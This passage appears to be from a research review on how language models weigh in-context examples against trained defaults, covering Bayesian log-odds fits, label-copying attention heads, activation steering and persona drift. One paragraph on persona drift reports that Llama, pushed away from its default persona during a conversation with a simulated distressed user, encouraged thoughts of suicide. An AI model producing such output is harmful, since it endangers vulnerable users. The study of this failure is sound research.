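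Krishna Kumar's reviews also show that evidence doesn't always shift the log-odds by a fixed amount. Eight correct examples raised the log-odds of the right label by only 0.3, while eight with swapped labels lowered them by 2.3. Part of this difference may come from a ceiling, since some reviews remain ambiguous however well the model understands the task. *Belief or Circuitry?* allows for such limits by fitting a floor and ceiling to the probability.

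Vision-language models show a similar effect of size. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples in the prompt helped Qwen3-VL models when an image contradicted the answer that training favoured. Larger models gained more and kept improving between 16 and 32 examples. Several older failures to override a default came from small models with few examples, so they don't set a general limit.

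### What the examples do inside the model

Gao and Gao also traced how examples influence the answer. Middle layers add the category of each example sentence to the vector of the label that follows it. At the end of the question, about ninety attention heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose category matches the question and copy them. About two dozen other heads, which the researchers call brakes, push against the most recent label. Replacing the output of twenty of the copying heads with their output from a prompt with a changed category reproduced about 60% of the change in the answer.

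This supports the earlier suggestion that attention brings in the influence of the examples. The evidence that feed-forward networks supply the default answer is weaker. Removing most of these networks' contributions at the question lowered the log-odds by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But the original log-odds were about three times as large with meaningful labels, so the proportional loss was similar.

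The copying heads respond to repetition as well as to the amount of evidence. The model gave the right arbitrary label about 20% of the time with one example per category, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao found a direction in the activations that indicates whether any label has occurred twice. When no label has repeated, the heads put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy little. Adding this direction to the activations made the heads attend more to the labels.

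To find out where this gate comes from, they trained small transformers from scratch. The gate appeared in all four of the runs that learned the task when labels that occurred only once were unreliable, but not when those labels were reliable. So training determines both the default answer and when context influences it.

### When the order of the examples matters

The formula by Bigelow and colleagues uses the number of examples but not their order. This is correct for a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent. But Liu found that one correctly labelled example at the end of the prompt could outweigh seven with the opposite label, raising accuracy from 0 to 100%. The same example had no effect at the start of the prompt.

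This also counts against the prediction from causal clustering that earlier tokens have more influence. Position encoding may contribute, but Gao and Gao's models also have a trained mechanism, in which the copying heads favour recent labels and the brakes partly correct for this. Reordering the same examples left the average log-odds unchanged but shifted the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. A formula that leaves out example order can therefore fit averages well and still predict individual prompts poorly.

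The order of the labels may also explain an abrupt drop in accuracy in Liu's experiments. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label in the prompt, Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dog descriptions correctly. With eight "cat" labels, accuracy fell to 0%. Liu interprets this as a threshold in the amount of evidence, but the change also removed the only "dog" label from the prompt, so the model had no correct label to copy. And if the position of that label matters as much as it did in the test with a single correction, the 42% could average prompts that almost always succeeded with prompts that almost always failed.

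Liu argues that the results with nonsense labels contradict a Bayesian explanation, because meaningless, varied labels should tell a learner nothing about the task. This holds if the learner considers only familiar concepts, but a learner that also considers the hypothesis "the answer is one of the labels shown" would respond much as the models did. Another experiment shows that a Bayesian explanation must include separate hypotheses about the answer's format. Its examples used "very positive" and "very negative" equally often, so they favoured neither sentiment, but they raised the probability that the answer began with "very" from under 0.1% to between 74 and 98%.

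Liu's other objection is that the right answer appears in the middle layers and then disappears. This is compatible with Bayes' rule, which relates the prompt to the final probabilities and does not constrain the layers between them, so the effect of order is the stronger objection.

### Beliefs that move back and forth

Most texts are more varied than a list of examples that all favor the same answer. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati et al., 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. A linear readout of layer 9 predicted them with a typical error of about one point, using activations from when the model had read only the story, not the question.

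The researchers then mapped the ratings and the activations separately into a few dimensions. The distances between emotions in the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. The effects of steering followed the same geometry. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. A single constant $a$ can't describe this, because one vector shifts several related answers at once.

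When applied at one layer, vectors taken from the linear readout lost their effect within a few layers, while difference-of-means vectors for the same concept remained effective. The formula's success with one kind of vector therefore may not extend to the other.

*Stories in Space* describes the changing ratings as trajectories from sentence to sentence, whereas the trajectories in the particle models run from layer to layer within a single pass. Smooth movement across sentences doesn't rule out basins across layers. It does show that the model's output can take many intermediate positions, which would be surprising if each emotion had only a few possible end states.

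### A good fit does not prove Bayesian updating

A system can perform like a Bayesian learner without updating like one. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* on small transformers they trained to choose between options with unknown rewards. Earlier theory had suggested that, under ideal conditions, such models carry out posterior sampling. This means drawing a guess about the rewards from current beliefs and choosing the best option under that guess.

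The tests used two properties that any such sampler must have. Histories with the same relevant totals, such as the number of times each option was tried and its total reward, must lead to the same choice probabilities. And if the model continues the history with its own predictions, its choice probabilities must stay the same on average, because data generated from a learner's own predictions can't systematically shift its beliefs.

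The transformers failed every test of the first property and all but two tests of the second, yet some of them earned almost as much as a true posterior sampler. Making the network insensitive to the order of the history didn't remove the other failures. With 5,000 samples per test, even small deviations become statistically significant, so the extremely low p-values don't mean the deviations were large. These networks were not language models, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues that found violations of the second property in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral.

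So the additive formula can summarise behaviour in the character experiments well even if the model represents neither a prior nor a likelihood. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages and didn't test these properties.

### Bayesian updating and basins compared

Both accounts allow a small change in the context to reverse an answer. In the particle picture, this happens when the last token crosses a border between basins. In the Bayesian formula, the log-odds pass smoothly through zero, and the change looks abrupt only when expressed as a probability.

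How abrupt the shift looks depends on the scale of the log-odds. With $b=-16$, $\gamma=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the crossover is still at 16 examples, but the probability rises from 11% at 12 examples to 87% at 20. At four examples it is only 0.03%, so the first examples seem to have no effect, although they have already moved the log-odds halfway from $-16$ to 0.

The first prediction from the particle models was that small pushes fade and the log-odds stay nearly flat until a push crosses a basin's border. But for moderate steering, the averages in the character experiment are consistent with a straight line in log-odds. This is evidence against simple basins, at least for the layer and vectors tested.

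Averaging weakens this evidence, however. If 100 prompts each switched from 2% to 98% at a different number of examples, the average would pass gradually through 50%, where its log-odds are zero, even though every prompt had log-odds near −3.9 or 3.9. A smooth average can therefore hide abrupt switches, and prompts are likely to vary in this way because the order of examples is known to matter.

Evidence from state-space models suggests that clustering is not necessary for context to shift a default answer. These models, such as Mamba, read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward, without attention between tokens. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, they also learned swapped labels, and their learning curves had qualitatively the same shape as those of models with attention. Context can therefore shift a default without attention, though attention may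 strengthen the effect, since models with it gained the most from additional examples.

The attention-ratio formula from the single-layer analysis offers a third explanation, in which more examples take a larger share of attention. Suppose eight examples attract as much attention as the question, and the log-odds move in proportion to the context's share. If full attention to the context would shift them by 6, then

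$$L=-4+6\,\frac{N}{N+8}.$$

These numbers make the result agree with the earlier Bayesian example at 0, 4 and 16 examples.

| Examples | Bayesian formula: log-odds | Probability | Attention share: log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 256 | 12 | over 99.99% | 1.8 | 86% |

In the Bayesian formula, the total shift doubles each time the number of examples quadruples. With the attention share, the shift levels off at 6. A real network has many layers, so its answer may not follow this single-layer curve, but the comparison shows why a good fit over a short range isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

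Gao and Gao tested the attention formula on the copying heads. With constants fitted to prompts of twelve examples, it predicted attention to the matching labels within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. With eighteen examples, it overestimated this attention for more than 90% of the heads. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, so adding labels mostly divided the same share among more of them. If this is typical, these heads' total attention to the matching labels can't explain why the effect of prompts grows with length. Possible explanations include clearer information in each label or the combined work of several layers.

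### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Experimenters should test for basins on individual prompts, because averaging across prompts can hide a jump in the log-odds. They should also compare the same prompt's activations with and without a small push, layer by layer. The Bayesian formula makes no prediction about layers, so if the log-odds followed a straight line at the output while the differences between activations shrank from layer to layer, neither account would be complete.

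Adding neutral text to a prompt could help distinguish the Bayesian formula from the attention formula. Suppose we add a thousand tokens of irrelevant prose to a prompt with 16 examples. The Bayesian formula predicts the same log-odds, because the number of informative examples hasn't changed. The attention formula predicts a weaker effect if the prose draws attention away from the examples. The experiment would have to vary the position of the prose, because adding distance between the examples and the question could have its own effect.

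Comparing a prompt of 16 different examples with one of four examples that each appear four times would show whether a model responds to information or to the number of tokens. An ideal learner that recognises a copy gains no new information from it, but each copy adds tokens that can attract attention. Repetition could also open the gate that Gao and Gao found, so every label should occur at least twice in both prompts.

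Finally, measuring $R$ and $P$ at 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples would test the central assumption of the Bayesian formula. Any two measurements can be split into a sum and a difference, so the split alone doesn't show how the influences combine. If $P$ stayed constant while $R$ doubled at each step, the default would be a fixed amount that the evidence has to outweigh. If $P$ shrank as the examples accumulated, the context would be weakening the default itself.

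## When models return to trained behaviour or ignore the context

A model can return to its default in two ways. Its later layers can shrink a displacement introduced at an earlier layer while it computes a single word. It can also stray from the question during a longer answer and then correct itself. The clustering theorems cover only the return across layers, because they describe how tokens change within one pass and leave out the choice of the next word.

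### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

If defaults have basins, a small push to a token's vector should hardly change the output, while a push across a basin's border should change it abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on individual prompts, which avoids the averaging that blurs the character experiment. The researchers took pairs of sentences about a house that were identical except for the last word, "very" or "in". As the model read the first sentence, they replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with a mixture of the last-token vectors from both sentences. They raised the second sentence's share from 0 to 1 and measured how far the output vector moved.

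In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, then barely changed again. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions. The log-odds of one candidate next word against the other followed a similar curve, so the jump isn't just an effect of the probability scale.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jump was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and grew steeper during training. In models with random weights, the curve was almost straight. Replacing the vector after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 made the jump smoother, but it was still clear. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

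Mixing two vectors in a straight line exaggerates the jump slightly. If the vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the mixture's direction turns twice as fast in the middle as at the ends. But models with random weights share this geometry, so training must account for most of the jump.

This is the best support so far for the prediction that the response stays flat and then changes abruptly, but it doesn't support token clustering as the cause. In the LessWrong comparisons, random weights drew tokens together more than trained ones did, yet random weights produce no stable regions. Those comparisons used different models, but they suggest that the regions come from something training adds. That fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that the feed-forward networks are mainly responsible for such barriers.

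The regions also don't seem to draw every token to one point. When the two sentences ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the mixture. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both vectors lay in the same region. A basin with a single attractor would have erased the difference. But the researchers scaled every curve to end at 1, so the curves don't show how large the difference was.

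In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested which changes to a token's vector have little effect on later layers. They rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 by a chosen angle, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, small rotations had almost no effect. Some of the rotations were in directions that represented concepts such as gender. The researchers found these directions by comparing sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

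To compare a concept direction with a mixture of two, they fitted the pushes that just break the flat stretch to

$$x^p+y^p=1 .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the parts of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push that would be enough along that direction alone. If $p=2$, only the overall size of the push matters. When the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for concept directions, which makes the mixture about 6% larger, and 2.03 for random directions, which makes it about 0.5% larger. The preference for concept directions is small, but it appeared in all six models.

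The researchers attribute the flat stretches to error correction. A network that stores more concepts than it has dimensions must suppress the interference between them while letting real signals through. The researchers acknowledge that flat stretches could also reflect broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns unusual vectors to the range the model normally produces. Flat stretches alone therefore don't show that a disposition has its own basin.

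These results are also compatible with the nearly straight lines in log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues found. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 with vectors that represented a character, which left fewer layers to dampen the effect. A model may suppress meaningless disturbances in its early layers and still respond smoothly to a meaningful change in its middle layers.

### How an injected vector fades

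Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the return across layers. They added concept vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the activations at each later layer with those from an undisturbed run. The disturbed and undisturbed activations became more similar in direction, and the displacement along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially. The growing similarity could just reflect the longer activation vectors in later layers, but the shrinking displacement shows that the layers removed the disturbance.

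A disturbance can fade where researchers inject it while its effects grow elsewhere. In another test, the researchers disturbed one of ten sentences in a prompt and asked the model which one. When they injected the disturbance at layer 2, the model chose correctly in up to 88% of cases, against 10% by chance. Attention had carried the information to the end of the prompt. When the test used five sentences, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the disturbed sentence. A readout of the last token gave the right answer in 28% of cases at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20.

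Injections from layer 11 onwards left the model at or below chance in the ten-sentence test. This partly fits the prediction that large pushes need enough remaining layers to take effect. But the extra layers seem to let attention pass on information rather than let a token move to another basin. The vectors also had equal lengths rather than equal angles, so the experiment doesn't compare layers fairly.

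The fading of a single injected vector is poor evidence that depth erases the context, because differences between real prompts can grow with depth. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared the activations that pairs of prompts produced in models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In all six groups of prompt pairs, the differences grew with depth relative to the size of the activations. One likely reason is that attention can bring in the context again at every layer, whereas the vector is injected only once. Many of the prompts also asked for different information, so the model had to separate them to answer.

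### Recovery while the model is writing

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied whether models correct themselves while an experimenter keeps pushing them off topic. They asked five models 38 questions that called for an explanation, and added a vector for an unrelated concept at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while the vector pushed it towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation, though this one still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

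The researchers set the strength of each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the answer contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right". The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
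| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 internal features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, restarted and improved in less than 1% of answers. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers generated without steering. Only one model recovered at a notable rate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training or design.

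The 26 features responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Switching off random features of similar activity didn't reduce recovery, so these 26 do contribute to it. Restarts were most common when steering was slightly below the usual strength, while stronger steering made the model repeat itself.

When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. Learning to produce a restart was apparently easier than learning to overcome the steering.

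Much of the recovery comes from the text in the context rather than from the layers. In one experiment, a steered model wrote off-topic openings, and the same model then continued them without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50%. Having the question and the off-topic words in the context was enough to trigger a correction. If the layers had pulled each token back to the default, the off-topic words would not have appeared.

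It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. In 447 recoveries, the researchers compared the text after the restart with two other continuations under the same steering. The continuation with no opening text scored 8.7 for relevance, the one that followed a relevant opening written without steering scored 30.4, and the text after a natural restart scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement. But they counted a restart as a recovery only if it improved the answer, so they selected only the natural restarts for success. This selection may explain part of the remaining difference.

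The rate of explicit recovery was low, but the models may also have returned to the topic without saying so. The researchers tried a broader scoring method to catch gradual returns, but it gave much higher scores than human raters did, so they didn't use it for their figures.

### How steering diverts attention from the prompt

Steering can also make a model ignore what its prompt contains. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a kind of steering that adds a vector $r$, with strength $m$, to the queries in the attention layers. If $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the keys of two tokens and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head, the ratio of attention between the tokens changes to

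$$\frac{A_a}{A_b}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{A_a}{A_b}\;e^{\,m\langle r,\,k_a-k_b\rangle/\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The exponential factor is 1 only if the steering vector matches both keys equally well. If one token gets 80% of the attention and steering lowers its score by 2 relative to all the others, its share falls to 35%.

In the tasks that Luo and colleagues examined, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and this effect grew with steering strength. Steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one case, the steered model wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

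The researchers first tried removing every part of the steering vector that changed the attention pattern, but this also removed most of the steering effect. They then removed only the parts that moved attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, in the 20% of heads most at risk. Mathematics accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and the steering stayed nearly as effective. Since the correction changes little else, the recovery is good evidence that diverted attention caused much of the loss in accuracy.

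They also steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a long text for a fact.

| Measure | Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used quotation marks | Steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Used quotation marks | Corrected steering | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |
| Found the fact | No steering | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Found the fact | Steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
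| Found the fact | Corrected steering | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |

Longer texts weakened both the steering and the model's use of the text. With the same vector, the log-odds of using quotation marks fell from 2.0 to −0.6. The additive log-odds model assumes that a given amount of steering always adds the same amount to the log-odds, which evidently did not happen here. However, that model describes vectors added to a token's whole activation, which change the queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs together. Luo and colleagues tested one such method and found an even larger drop in mathematics performance, to 14.0%, but didn't analyse its cause.

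### Steered states that later tokens read

While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Steering can change what the model stores, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) shows that a single edit to the stored keys and values can steer the text that follows. So an experimenter who steers every token affects each new token directly and may affect it again through its attention to earlier tokens.

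Long conversations give some evidence that the effects build up. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns. With a standard steering vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model began repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell from 93% to 80%, even though slightly more replies were about the concept by the end. A steering effect that grew over the conversation would produce this pattern, making replies more focused on the concept but less fluent.

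*VERS* (2026) reports almost no build-up in a different setting. It steered a reasoning model, which writes out its working, at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to remove expressions of doubt. The steering removed 99 to 100% of these expressions at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph. The edited states in the store changed later tokens very little.

The attention formula may reconcile these findings. If all tokens receive equal attention, edited tokens get 0.9% of it when 36 of 4,000 are edited, and all of it when every token is edited. Nobody has tested this explanation across both settings, and repetitive replies could also cause further repetition by being in the context. To separate the two causes, experimenters could recompute the stored states from the conversation's text without steering, then let the model continue with steering as before. If fluency recovered, the original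 stored states were the cause.

### A switch between context and memory

When a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the model has to use one or the other. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the network that controls which one the model uses. In a typical prompt, they stated that Paris is in England, told the model either to follow or to ignore the context, and asked where Paris is. They counted an item as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 got 85 to 95% of items right.

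The researchers then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other, and searched for the layers where this changed the answer from England to France or back. In each model they found a single direction in one layer that encodes the choice. Changing the activation along this direction switched the model between answering from the context and answering from its stored knowledge.

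The same direction also worked in versions of the models the researchers had not fine-tuned, including base models, and with prompts that contained no instruction to follow or ignore the context. So the fine-tuning probably taught the models to connect the instruction to a switch earlier training had already produced.

This challenges the idea that geometry alone limits how much context influences a model. The false statement, the question and the stored fact were the same in both cases, so the amount of contrary text and the strength of the default didn't change. A rule based on the number of context tokens, their similarity to the question and the spectral gap would predict the same answer in both cases, yet the model could give either.

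The theorems still hold because the switch is itself a displacement that changes what later layers do. But we can't use them to predict how much influence a prompt has without knowing how training built such switches. Depending on the case, a trained switch could make one sentence decisive or a hundred irrelevant. Gao and Gao found another example, a mechanism that uses evidence from labels only once a label has appeared twice.

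Minder and colleagues tested simple factual conflicts, so their results don't show that the same direction controls whether a model takes on a character or keeps to its safety training.

### Drift away from the default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, ran the 275-role experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers, and used the resulting direction to measure how far a model is from its default persona. The main direction along which the roles varied was closely related to this one, and the default persona lay within 3% of one end of its range. On the next nine directions, the default persona lay in or near the middle half of the range. This held in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

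Steering away from the default made the models more willing to take on other identities. Conversations about emotional distress or the model's own workings also moved the models away from their default without any steering, while coding and practical questions kept them near it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged thoughts of suicide. Keeping the activations within their normal range on the scale made harmful and bizarre answers rarer without reducing the models' abilities.

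Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers a model to its default persona. This is weaker evidence about the particle picture than it seems, because a drifting conversation stays in the context and each new answer starts from a different arrangement of tokens. The persona could drift from turn to turn even if the layers strongly contract small pushes in every pass. It would help to ask a coding question after the drift, with the whole conversation still in the context, and see whether the model returns to its default.

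The default persona seems to come partly from the initial training on text. In Gemma, the main directions of variation between roles were nearly identical before and after assistant training. The LessWrong experiment *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained only small vectors added at each layer. Training on as few as 1,250 sample conversations made the model behave like an assistant. This supports the view that assistant training largely selects a character the base model can already produce. However, one of the best versions typically managed only six to eight exchanges before it began to invent further turns of the conversation.

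*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that drift in other conversations fluctuated around a steady level over about ten turns instead of growing. The researchers measured drift at each turn as the gap between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for keeping to the original goal. The larger the gap at one turn, the more it tended to shrink at the next, which they interpret as a restoring force.

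The results count against unlimited drift in these tasks, but they don't demonstrate a basin. If the gap varied at random around a fixed average, a smaller value would usually follow a large one even with nothing pulling the model back. A steady gap between two different models may also reflect only their ordinary differences.

### Early and late context

Liu's single correct label worked only at the end of the prompt, which is evidence against the prediction that earlier tokens have more influence. Dongre and colleagues' reminders also show that late text can be effective. When they restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns, the estimated long-run gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. The gap dropped immediately in most models, though it later grew again in some. A reminder both repeats an instruction and places it late, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect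 of position.

A long history may still weaken a new instruction. *Memory Inception* (2026) tested dialogues in which the guidance changed partway through. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.438 overall for following the new guidance, but 0.344 in dialogues of 24 turns. The earlier turns could have acted as contrary examples, so this result does not show that early tokens influence the model more because of their position either.

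A model can still find a relevant passage in a long text. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the unsteered Llama model found the fact in 97.8% of 16,000-token texts. In the earlier example with a sharpness of 9 and a similarity margin of 0.5, one relevant token would receive only 0.6% of the attention at that length. To receive half, its score after multiplication by the sharpness would have to exceed the others by 9.7 instead of 4.5. Trained heads must either separate relevant from irrelevant text much better than in that example or work with a very small share of attention.

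A direct test would place the same instruction at the start, middle and end of otherwise identical conversations and measure the log-odds that the model follows it. The test would include both instructions that agree with the model's default and instructions that oppose it. A trained preference for recent instructions could favour the end in both cases, while a basin should make position matter most when the instruction opposes the default.
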